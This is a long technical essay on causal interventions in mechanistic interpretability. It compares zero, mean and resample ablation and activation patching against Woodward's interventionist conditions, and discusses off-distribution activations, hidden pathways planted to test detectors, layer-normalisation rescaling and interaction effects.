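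Woodward's later wording, in the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, separates the two issues. Under one condition, nothing that causes $I$ may also affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. Paired patching fails this condition because the original prompt both causes $I$ and affects $Y$ by such a route. It meets another condition, which requires $I$ to leave $Y$'s other causes at their existing values, except for those on the path through $X$.

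The dependence on the prompt matters when researchers average over many pairs. Suppose a head influences the answer on only half of the prompts, and swapping the names changes its activation on exactly those prompts. Every change then affects the answer, whereas independent draws would also change the activation on the other half, where the head has no influence. The result for each pair is sound either way, but the average describes the effect of the changes the researcher chose.

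### Whether an off-distribution value opens another path

Zero ablation meets these conditions as well as resample ablation does, and better than paired patching, yet many researchers trust it least. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that can occur, and favors using values from other inputs. If that argument is right, zero ablation should fall short of an ideal intervention in some respect.

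*Woodward Interventionism*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity project, suggests that zero ablation violates condition 3. It argues that setting a component to zero may trigger nonlinear reactions in layer normalisation or in the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, and that these reactions form a confounding path. The page's summary of Woodward is a poor guide to the theory because it leaves out conditions 2 and 4, but the suggestion is worth testing.

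Research on activation patching describes something similar. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless departures from the natural distribution, which do not affect later computation, from pernicious ones, which can activate "hidden pathways". *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that a hidden pathway can produce the hoped-for behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses.

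A small constructed network shows where such a pathway lies. Its first component outputs 4 or 6, equally often. Two later units read this number $a$, and the network's output is their sum:

$$Y = \max(0,\, a-3) + \max(0,\, 2-a)$$

On ordinary inputs the second unit always outputs 0, so $Y$ is 1 or 3. Zero ablation makes the first unit output 0 and the second unit output 2. $Y$ is then 2, which is off by 1 in either case, giving a mean squared error of 1. Without the second unit the error would have been 5, as it was for component A, so the hidden pathway masks most of the damage.

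But the intervention still reaches the output only through $a$. The code changes $a$, which changes the second unit, which changes $Y$. The second unit occupies the same position as the bacterium in Woodward's drug trial, so condition 3 holds. It also holds with layer normalisation, because the rescaling factor that an ablation alters is an effect of $X$ on the path to $Y$.

In his papers of 1997 and 2000, Woodward requires that an intervention not change the causal relationships between $Y$ and its other causes. Ablation meets this condition because it leaves every later weight and function as it was. A defender of the confounding-path view could argue that zeroing a component violates the condition if the other components then count for more or less than before. But that reading would rule out clean interventions on any cause that interacts with others. When two switches control a lamp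 in series, closing one determines whether the other has any effect, and closing it is still an intervention on that switch alone. Rewiring the lamp, or retraining the later layers, would violate the condition.

The confounding-path view is correct when the ablation overwrites more than $X$. Suppose $X$ is only the choice of name that a name mover head's output carries. Zeroing the head also removes the signal that a name belongs in this place, which affects the answer without passing through $X$ and so violates condition 3. An activation from an ordinary sentence would also violate condition 3 if it changed both the choice of name and this signal, so the violation does not depend on zero being off-distribution.

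Unusual combinations of activations are not a violation either, and condition 4 practically requires them. Fixing the barometer at "high" during a storm creates a combination that a working barometer would never produce, but without such combinations the experimenter could not separate the effect of the reading from that of the pressure. Likewise, if one head's activation always changes along with another's, separating their effects requires combinations that the model would not normally produce.

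### Leaving the range of invariance

The alternative is that zero ablation is a clean intervention that goes outside the range in which a relation is invariant. This describes the constructed network better. When $a$ is at least 3, the output is $a - 3$. Extending that rule to $a = 0$ predicts an output of $-3$, but the actual output is 2. The prediction fails because the rule doesn't hold at $a = 0$, not because the intervention affects the output by a route that bypasses $a$.

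Removing a component is similar to withholding all water from Woodward's plant. The plant dies from lack of water, which shows that it needs water but gives very little information about how much taller it would grow with an extra cup a week. Similarly, removing a component can show whether a behaviour survives without it, but finding out how the component's ordinary variation affects the model's answer requires a different experiment.

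One objection is that it is unclear what has failed to be invariant. A trained network is a fixed function, so for a given prompt and given states of the other components, every possible value of $a$ produces a definite output. The displayed formula for $Y$ is correct at 0 as well as at 4 and 6.

Whether an ablation goes too far depends on the generalisation the researcher is testing. An interpretability result is usually a claim much shorter than the network's full function, such as "this head copies the name it attends to". Woodward's account is about generalisations of this sort, which can explain what happens within their range even if they break down outside it and nobody knows exactly where the range ends. For example, zero is outside the range of "the output equals $a - 3$" but not of "the output depends on $a$".

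*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) makes the range part of the definition of a valid explanation. Take a system $S$, a simpler model $E$ that is meant to explain it, and a chosen set of interventions. The explanation counts as valid for that set if every intervention $i$ in it satisfies

$$P_E(\hat{Y} \mid i) \approx P_S(Y \mid i)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the explanation's counterpart of the real output $Y$. In words, the explanation has to predict roughly the right outcomes for every intervention in the set. The rule $a - 3$ is valid relative to the replacement values 4, 5 and 6, which covers resample and mean ablation, but not relative to a set that includes 0.

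This gives a better argument for resampling than the claim that it is more surgical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value with its value from another input, use only values that the variable takes on actual inputs. They therefore keep $X$ within the range that an explanation of normal operation has to cover. A mean may or may not fall in that range. In this network the component never outputs its mean, 5, but the rule still holds there. For component C, which outputs −2 or +2 and feeds an absolute-value function, the mean falls outside the range.

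Resample ablation keeps the replaced activation within its ordinary range, but the rest of the network remains in the state that the original prompt produced. An ordinary activation may have a quite different effect in that state.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines how much of an ablation's effect a random perturbation of the same size at the same place would also produce. The random perturbation is an intervention on the same $X$ by Woodward's conditions, provided that it overwrites the activation. If it does as much damage as the ablation, the output is sensitive to a change in $X$ of that size, and the ablation gives no particular reason to think that the removed information was important.

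### Values that a component never takes

Woodward's definition of a cause refers to *possible* interventions, but he uses "possible" broadly enough to include interventions that may be physically impossible. Zero ablation is therefore not ruled out just because the component never takes the value zero. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, even though there may be no physical way to change it without also disturbing the tides by another route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, it is enough that Newtonian mechanics provides a principled answer to what would happen. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* adds the example of an instantaneous impulse. No real force acts instantaneously, but physicists treat such impulses with the Dirac delta function, which is mathematically coherent and lets them make sensible predictions.

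A neural network passes this test because it computes an output for any vector of the right length, so the researcher can perform the intervention rather than just imagine it. Woodward excludes some changes as meaningless, such as turning a raven into a kitten while it remains the same individual, but a network with one activation set to zero is still recognisably the same network.

If zero is a possible value of component C, then C is a cause of the output, because setting it to 0 changes the output and one such intervention is enough. By this standard, almost any component that writes to the last token position is a cause of the logit difference, because a researcher could replace its output with a vector that directly raises the logit for "Mary". A circuit that included every such cause would contain much of the network.

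If only natural values count as possible, a component that always outputs 5 has one possible value, and no intervention on it is possible. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, shows that Woodward has treated such cases in two ways. On the most plausible reading of the 2003 book, the claim that $X$ causes $Y$ is false if no intervention on $X$ is possible. In a 2008 paper, Woodward treats such a claim as ill-defined. Either way, nobody could say that the model's output depends on the 5, although that output would change if the 5 were removed. The 2000 paper avoids this by excluding only variables that can take a single value for logical or conceptual reasons, and no such reason makes the component always output 5.

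It seems better to allow the unnatural values and specify which change in value a claim is about. Changing component C from −2 to +2 has no effect on the output, but setting it to zero does. Both statements are true, and a researcher can decide which one bears on the question. Zero ablation often fails the requirement by Craver and colleagues that imposed states overlap with normal ones, but this doesn't disqualify it as an intervention in Woodward's sense.

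### One activation, several variables

Condition 3 raised the problem of a variable narrower than the activation. A variable can also be too coarse. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes a well-known case from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced the disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease, and a diet can raise the total by raising either one.

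*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) concludes that an intervention on total cholesterol isn't well defined, because it doesn't specify how much of the change is in LDL and how much is in HDL. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) calls this an "ambiguous intervention", a term from Spirtes and Scheines.

Ablation looks much like the cholesterol trials if it is described as removing a component. Zero ablation of a name mover head removes both the signal that a name belongs here and the choice of name, while mean and resample ablation affect only the choice. A paper could describe any of the three as "we ablated the head", and their results could conflict for the same reason the trials' results did.

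Only the word "removing" is ambiguous, though. The code writes a particular vector into the residual stream, which fixes every component, as if a doctor had set LDL and HDL separately. Each method is therefore a well-defined intervention when $X$ is the full vector, but we still don't know which of the changes in the vector made the difference.

Comparing the methods can partly settle that. The original run contains both the constant part $m$ and the varying part $d(x)$ of the activation, the mean-ablated run contains only $m$, and the zero-ablated run contains neither. The difference between the first two runs is the effect of the varying part, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the constant part when the varying part is absent. For component A, whose intact output of 1 or 3 becomes 2 under mean ablation and 0 under zero ablation, the varying part accounts for a shift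 of 1 up or down and the constant part for a shift of 2. This comparison can only separate the constant part from the varying part. If the varying part carries two kinds of information, such as the name and its position in the sentence, all three methods change them together. To change one without the other, the researcher would first have to find out which directions in the vector carry each kind.

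## Activation states the network does not produce on its own

An activation is off-distribution if the network never or very rarely produces it on ordinary inputs without intervention. A combination of activations is off-distribution if the network never or very rarely produces them together under those conditions, even if each one is common alone. An ablation can therefore put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, even when the replacement value is an ordinary one.

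### Two components that always agree

Suppose two components have activations that are single numbers, $a$ and $b$. On half of ordinary inputs both are 4, and on the other half both are 6. A later unit computes $|a-b|$, so it outputs 0 on every ordinary input. Different ablations affect that unit as follows.

| Ablation | Pairs (a, b) that the later unit reads | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| Resample a | (4, 4), (6, 6), (4, 6), (6, 4) | 0 or 2 |
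| Replace a with its mean | (5, 4), (5, 6) | 1 |
| Zero a | (0, 4), (0, 6) | 4 or 6 |
| Resample both from one other input | (4, 4), (6, 6) | 0 |
| Resample both separately | (4, 4), (6, 6), (4, 6), (6, 4) | 0 or 2 |
| Replace both with their means | (5, 5) | 0 |
| Zero both | (0, 0) | 0 |

Resampling $a$ alone creates a mismatch half the time. The network often produces 4 and 6 separately, but never as a pair. If the later unit feeds into the answer, the mismatch changes the answer, and a researcher may conclude that the model uses $a$ to tell one input from another, even though on ordinary inputs that unit outputs 0 whichever value $a$ has. The network never produces the pairs (5, 5) and (0, 0) either, but they do no damage.

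On ordinary inputs the pairs follow the joint distribution $p(a,b)$. Resampling $a$ independently produces pairs that follow $p(a)\,p(b)$ instead. The two distributions match only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, which is rare in a real network because its components read the same prompt and one another's outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablation may create a set of activations that no input could produce. Paired patching reduces the mismatch, because most components behave similarly on two nearly identical prompts, but the patched component still reflects one prompt while its neighbours reflect the other. Woodward's conditions permit such combinations, so the difficulty is what a researcher may infer from them.

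### Swapping coordinates

Grant and colleagues prove that mismatches are almost unavoidable if one swaps enough values. In their simplest case an activation has two coordinates, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take $c + (r, 0)$ from the right-hand edge of the disc and $c + (0, r)$ from the top. Copying the first coordinate of the one into the other gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

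$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r > r$$

So the new activation lies outside the disc, although each of its coordinates came from a point inside it. By a general theorem, some swaps leave a set of activations whenever the set lacks a combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. A convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, has every combination only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The set containing (4, 4) and (6, 6) lacks (4, 6), so some swaps leave it. The theorem does not show that most swaps leave such a set, or that those that leave go far.

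Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from those the network produces on its own, using Llama-based language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds to an activation the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a few features and then rebuilds it, usually with some error. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new coordinates for an activation so that swapping some of them between two inputs changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts.

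For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. This distance was always larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless departures and hidden pathways

Some departures have no effect on later computation. Let $\psi$ be the part of the network that runs after the intervention and $X$ a set of activations it might receive. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that $\psi$ ignores:

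$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

For the unit that computes $|a-b|$, the change (1, 1) is in this set, so moving from (4, 4) to (5, 5) is harmless. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that does not affect the final output may still alter the layers in between, which would mislead someone studying those layers.

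Other departures activate hidden pathways, which are units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output under intervention. Grant and colleagues also construct a network with two values that always agree. It decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

where $h_1 = h_2$ on every natural input, so that only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which $y$ is also −1. The patched run reproduces the other input's answer exactly, and a researcher would naturally take this as proof that $h_2$ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in trained networks, so the example shows that the error is possible and says little about how common it is.

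Their example of mean-difference patching uses a score built from three units:

$$s = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5) + \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

A positive score means class A. The natural class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. The natural class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both score 0. The third unit is inactive on all four. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), makes the network classify both class B activations as class A. The first, (0, 0, 1, 0), changes class only because the third unit switches on.

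As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. The score falls to zero, and they conclude that the unnatural activation caused the success. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the nearest point is the mean of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network scores at zero and would fail to recognise as class A whatever the intervention had been. Moving the other patched activation to the same point also undoes its success, even though that success involved only an ordinary unit.

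A departure can also seem harmless until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the patched activation yields class A, as intended, when a separate context value is below 0.75, but class C when the value is higher. Natural inputs never yield class C when the context value is below 1. Finding every such change would require testing every context.

To reduce departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that DAS minimises during training:

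$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},\, h_{CL})$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the activation after the intervention. The target, $h_{CL}$, is an average of natural activations from inputs that already have the properties the intervention is meant to produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering DAS's accuracy.

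In a small artificial network, training with a version of this term alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. Directions learned with smaller departures were also more accurate on classes absent from their training, and the size of the departure accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy across 30 training runs. But the term penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones. Its target is also an average, and the three-unit network does not classify the average activation of class A as A.

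### The earlier dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about methods that patch only one direction of an activation, because such a patch might activate a hidden pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patched direction can combine two unrelated directions. Along the first, the activation differs between the two inputs, but no later component uses the difference. The activation never varies along the second, though any change there would affect the output.

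Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network that copies its input $x$, with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The diagonal therefore seems to store the input, but the network normally carries it through $h_3$, and $h_2$ is always 0. They reported a similar direction for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the circuit found by Wang and colleagues.

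Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the proposed test for interpretability illusions also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether patching still works. Applying it to $h_3$, the route the toy network really uses, lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. This drop is weak evidence against an explanation, because activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore.

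Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP directions produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time. They were right about the test, since even patching $h_3$ alone creates the unnatural combination (1, 0, 5), which is harmless because nothing downstream uses $h_1$. But the toy network still shows that a patch can succeed through a pathway the network never uses. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

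### Pathways planted in language models

Neither side could be certain which interventions on a trained model succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen, in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model chooses between "are" and "is" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

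Each planted unit computes

$$\max(0,\ u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP block at the last position, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than $u \cdot x$ ever gets on the benchmark prompts. The unit is silent on all those prompts, so the model's decisions do not change. An intervention that pushes $x$ far enough along $u$ switches it on.

Liu and Chen connected the planted units to the rest of the model in four ways. The units wrote directly to the residual stream, drove one existing neuron, drove 64 existing neurons, or drove 128 existing neurons while keeping each within its natural range. With the 128 neurons, only the combination of activations is unnatural, as with the pair (4, 6).

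The experiments comprised 1,405,500 interventions. An intervention counts as successful if the model switches to the other prompt's answer. The success is due to the wrong mechanism if the model returns to its original answer when the planted units are turned off.

#### Distance from natural activations

Liu and Chen tried to detect these cases by measuring how far the altered activation lies from natural ones, but this worked poorly. They tested two distances, one to the nearest natural activation and one to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine success, where 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway. Neither distance exceeded 0.62 on either task.

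Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often requires a larger one. When they included unsuccessful interventions and used the two distances to identify those that got most of their decision margin from a planted pathway, the scores were between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance therefore helps to find interventions that trigger a pathway, but it doesn't help to judge whether a success can be trusted, which is what a researcher usually wants to know.

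Two other measures did better in some cases but were inconsistent. One was Mahalanobis distance, which divides the departure in each direction by the natural spread in that direction. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), for studying models that score other models' answers, flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It then labels the departure pernicious if the patch changes the score by at least 10% of the original difference, but a genuine mechanism can have an effect that large. The distance threshold of 2 is also far too low for long vectors, because the squared distance averages about $d$ over natural activations with $d$ coordinates. With 768 coordinates, a typical natural activation would have a distance of about 28.

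*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also defends its interventions on Gemma 3 by arguing that the altered activations stay close to natural ones. They kept almost the same direction as the originals and between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. The same methods shifted activations similarly at a neighbouring token position, but intervening there had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. Although this comparison is good evidence against general disruption, closeness alone is weak evidence against a hidden pathway, given Liu and Chen's results.

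#### A downstream test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. They reran the model while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If $L$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $L_\Pi$ the logit difference with the neurons held in range, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution is

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(L)\,(L - L_\Pi)\right)}{\mathrm{median}\,|L_{\text{natural}}|}$$

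A value of 1 means that holding the neurons in range removed as much decision margin as a typical natural prompt has. Among successful interventions, the test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 whenever the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. Part of this performance comes from how the cases were labelled. Liu and Chen labelled them by switching the new units off, which is nearly the same operation as holding them in range when the units are silent on every natural prompt.

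The test did much worse when every neuron stayed in range, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A second version first moves the later activations towards nearby natural combinations. It scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task and 0.57 on GPT-2's. Detecting unnatural combinations of ordinary values is therefore still an open problem.

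Methods that learn where to intervene also used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that drive neurons out of range, those pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% to 76% and was highest in Qwen. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural downstream activity during training reduced the share on the gender task from nearly all to under 5%. But when DAS could not use the genuine direction, almost all its remaining successes on that task still went through the planted pathways.

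#### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen measured the share of successful interventions in unmodified models that had an HPC above 1. For ordinary patches, mean-difference patches and standard DAS, this share was at most 0.8% for every model and task, and it was zero for patches that swapped the whole activation. They also tested a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction found by standard DAS or the directions in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with one high-variance direction excluded, none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1.

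Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four high-variance directions excluded, about 30% of the successes on the verb task exceeded 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12% to 14% on the gender task. All of these involved the last token position and drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, nobody can test the suspected mechanism by switching it off.

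In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence that successful patches rarely depend on extreme neuron activations, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of ordinary values, which are the risk with resample ablation.

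### Direct measurements of zero and mean ablation

These experiments tested patching from one input to another, mean differences, rebuilt activations and learned subspaces, but not zero or mean ablation. The high rates for DAS are a particularly poor guide to these two methods, because DAS training searches for any direction that changes the answer, while zero and mean ablation involve no search.

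Miller and colleagues state the usual view that zero ablation can take a model far off-distribution, while mean and resample ablation keep it closer. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains the difference by noting that zeroing an irrelevant head may disturb relevant later components. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) divides the damage into lost information and a shift of the residual stream away from its natural distribution. Replacing an activation with any constant removes the same information about the input, so any difference in damage between two constants must have another source.

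#### A few very large activations

That difference can be enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined a few unusually large numbers in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero where they first appear raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to infinity. Setting them to their means left it at 5.47 on one collection of articles, a negligible change. In the 13-billion-parameter version, perplexity was 5,729 with zeros and 4.88 with means. Both replacements remove any information the numbers carry about the input, so nearly all the damage came from moving them to a value at which the model fails. Here the squared mean $\lVert m \rVert^2$ is far larger than the variance $V$.

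Replacing activations with their mean can also do damage. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) overwrote four large coordinates in models that combine ordinary attention with a variant that takes less compute. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 14.73 with zeros and 14.88 with means, compared with 9.50 when four random coordinates were zeroed. In the 340-million-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 51.97, 19.96 and 14.61. The means may have raised perplexity because the models depend on the variation in those coordinates as well as their typical size.

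#### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation provides a more direct way to see an ablation disturb later computation. Before turning the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a scale factor proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number and so amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head whose output goes straight to this last step:

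$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the scale factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token. Suppose this logit is 15 and the ablation removes a contribution of 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. If the ratio is 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08, so a head that raised the logit appears to have lowered it.

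Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. They suggest that a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream when both raise the correct token's logit, so removing the output reduces the stream's norm. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct contribution to it had been positive.

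Across many layers and several models, they estimate that rescaling after resample ablation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. They treat this figure as rough because it varies greatly between tokens. Rescaling multiplies a single logit and the logit difference by the same ratio, but it usually changes the logit difference by less because the logit difference is usually smaller. For GPT-2 small on IOI, where the logit difference averages 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds only about 0.07.

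One remedy is to freeze layer normalisation by reusing the scale factors from the clean run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this in GPT-2 small while ablating the name mover heads, whose function is then partly taken over by backup heads. The backup heads kept 81% of their increase in activity, so most of that increase was not caused by rescaling. The average change in the remaining heads went from about zero to slightly negative.

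Freezing the normalisation scale factor also creates an unnatural state. Normalisation always gives its output vector the same length, apart from the effect of fixed weights, but with a frozen scale factor that length can vary. Other steps in the network are also nonlinear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of the GPT-2 models in which a linear transformation replaces normalisation with little loss of performance. Attribution patching, a fast linear approximation to activation patching, worked no better in those versions, so other nonlinear steps must account for its errors.

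#### Mean ablation against perturbations of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares mean ablation with random perturbations of the same size. For each block in an image classifier, it computes the change that mean ablation makes to the block's output, then applies the same numbers in a shuffled order, which removes any connection between the change and what the block computed.

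In the smallest MambaVision model, mean-ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much damage, so most of that small loss reflects how sensitive the network is at each point. The result was different in DeiT-Small, a classifier built only from attention and MLP blocks. There, mean ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled change in five of twelve layers and less in two. In the first layer, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled change lowered it by 10.1, so a change of the same size can do much more damage in an unnatural direction.

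The experiment also compared mean ablation with resampling in the smallest MambaVision model. If mean ablation did most of its damage because the mean is unnatural, substituting an output from another image should have done less. Instead, resampling did significantly more damage in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. The study attributes this to the larger change that resampling makes.

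## How a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network

When a researcher overwrites one component, the later components that read from it also change. Those changes are part of the ablation's result because they carry the component's effect to the output. The rest of the network stays as the prompt left it, and its state can determine how large the effect is. That state changes if the researcher uses a different prompt or overwrites more of the network, so replacing the same component with the same value may then do a different amount of damage.

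### A product of two activations

Suppose a network's output is $a \times b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two components that don't affect each other. Changing $a$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1 if $b$ is 1, but has no effect if $b$ is 0. Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires holding $b$ fixed, but the effect of changing $a$ depends on the value at which $b$ is held.

Now let both activations be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting $a$ in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0. Restoring $a$ in the corrupted run gives $1 \times 0$, so the output stays at 0. One experiment suggests that $a$ is essential and the other that it is irrelevant. With other functions the results differ in other ways:

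| Output | Effect of corrupting a | Effect of restoring a | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The product behaves like an AND gate and the maximum like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss both cases in their toy circuit. They compare AND gates to an attention head that depends on an earlier one, and OR gates to redundant backup heads. They recommend considering this difference when choosing the direction of patching.

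Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the asymmetry to tell the structures apart. They search for a circuit once by corrupting clean runs and once by restoring corrupted runs. An edge that appears only in the first search belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the second belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both feeds a sum. The two searches must be about equally strict, or edges that feed a sum will be misclassified.

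### The natural indirect effect

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses the asymmetry using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is a component's activation. The natural indirect effect is how much the output changes if the network processes the clean prompt but that one component has the activation it would have on the corrupted prompt.

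Let $Y(p, q)$ be the output, such as a logit difference, when the network runs on prompt $p$ with the component's activation taken from prompt $q$. If $x$ is the clean prompt and $\hat{x}$ the corrupted one, the natural indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(x, x) - Y(x, \hat{x})\,]$$

This is what a researcher measures by corrupting a clean run. Restoring a corrupted run measures the pure indirect effect:

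$$\mathrm{PIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(\hat{x}, x) - Y(\hat{x}, \hat{x})\,]$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction term:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(x,x) - Y(x,\hat{x}) - Y(\hat{x},x) + Y(\hat{x},\hat{x})\,]$$

In the product example, NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is 1. Restoring $b$ alone also has no effect, so the whole effect of changing the prompt comes from interaction.

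Transformers are especially prone to interactions because the residual stream carries information around every component, along routes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the bypass. Patching one head leaves the bypass unchanged, and later nonlinear steps combine it with the head's patched output.

They describe the interaction as hidden inside the usual patching score, and PIE as the effect that flows only through the component. Both NIE and PIE come from making the same change to the same component, NIE against the clean background and PIE against the corrupted one. NIE is therefore not a contaminated version of PIE, though their wording makes PIE sound like the true effect. If the question is what the component contributes when the model solves the task, the clean background is the relevant one and the interaction should be included.

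### How distance and curvature limit the interaction

Let $z$ be the residual stream just after the component has added its output, and let $\Psi(z)$ be the final output as a function of that stream. Changing the component from its corrupted to its clean activation moves the stream by $\delta_a$, and doing the same to the bypass moves it by $\delta_B$. If the stream is $\hat{z}$ in the corrupted run, the four runs in the formula for INT put it at the corners of a parallelogram:

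$$\hat{z}, \qquad \hat{z} + \delta_a, \qquad \hat{z} + \delta_B, \qquad \hat{z} + \delta_a + \delta_B$$

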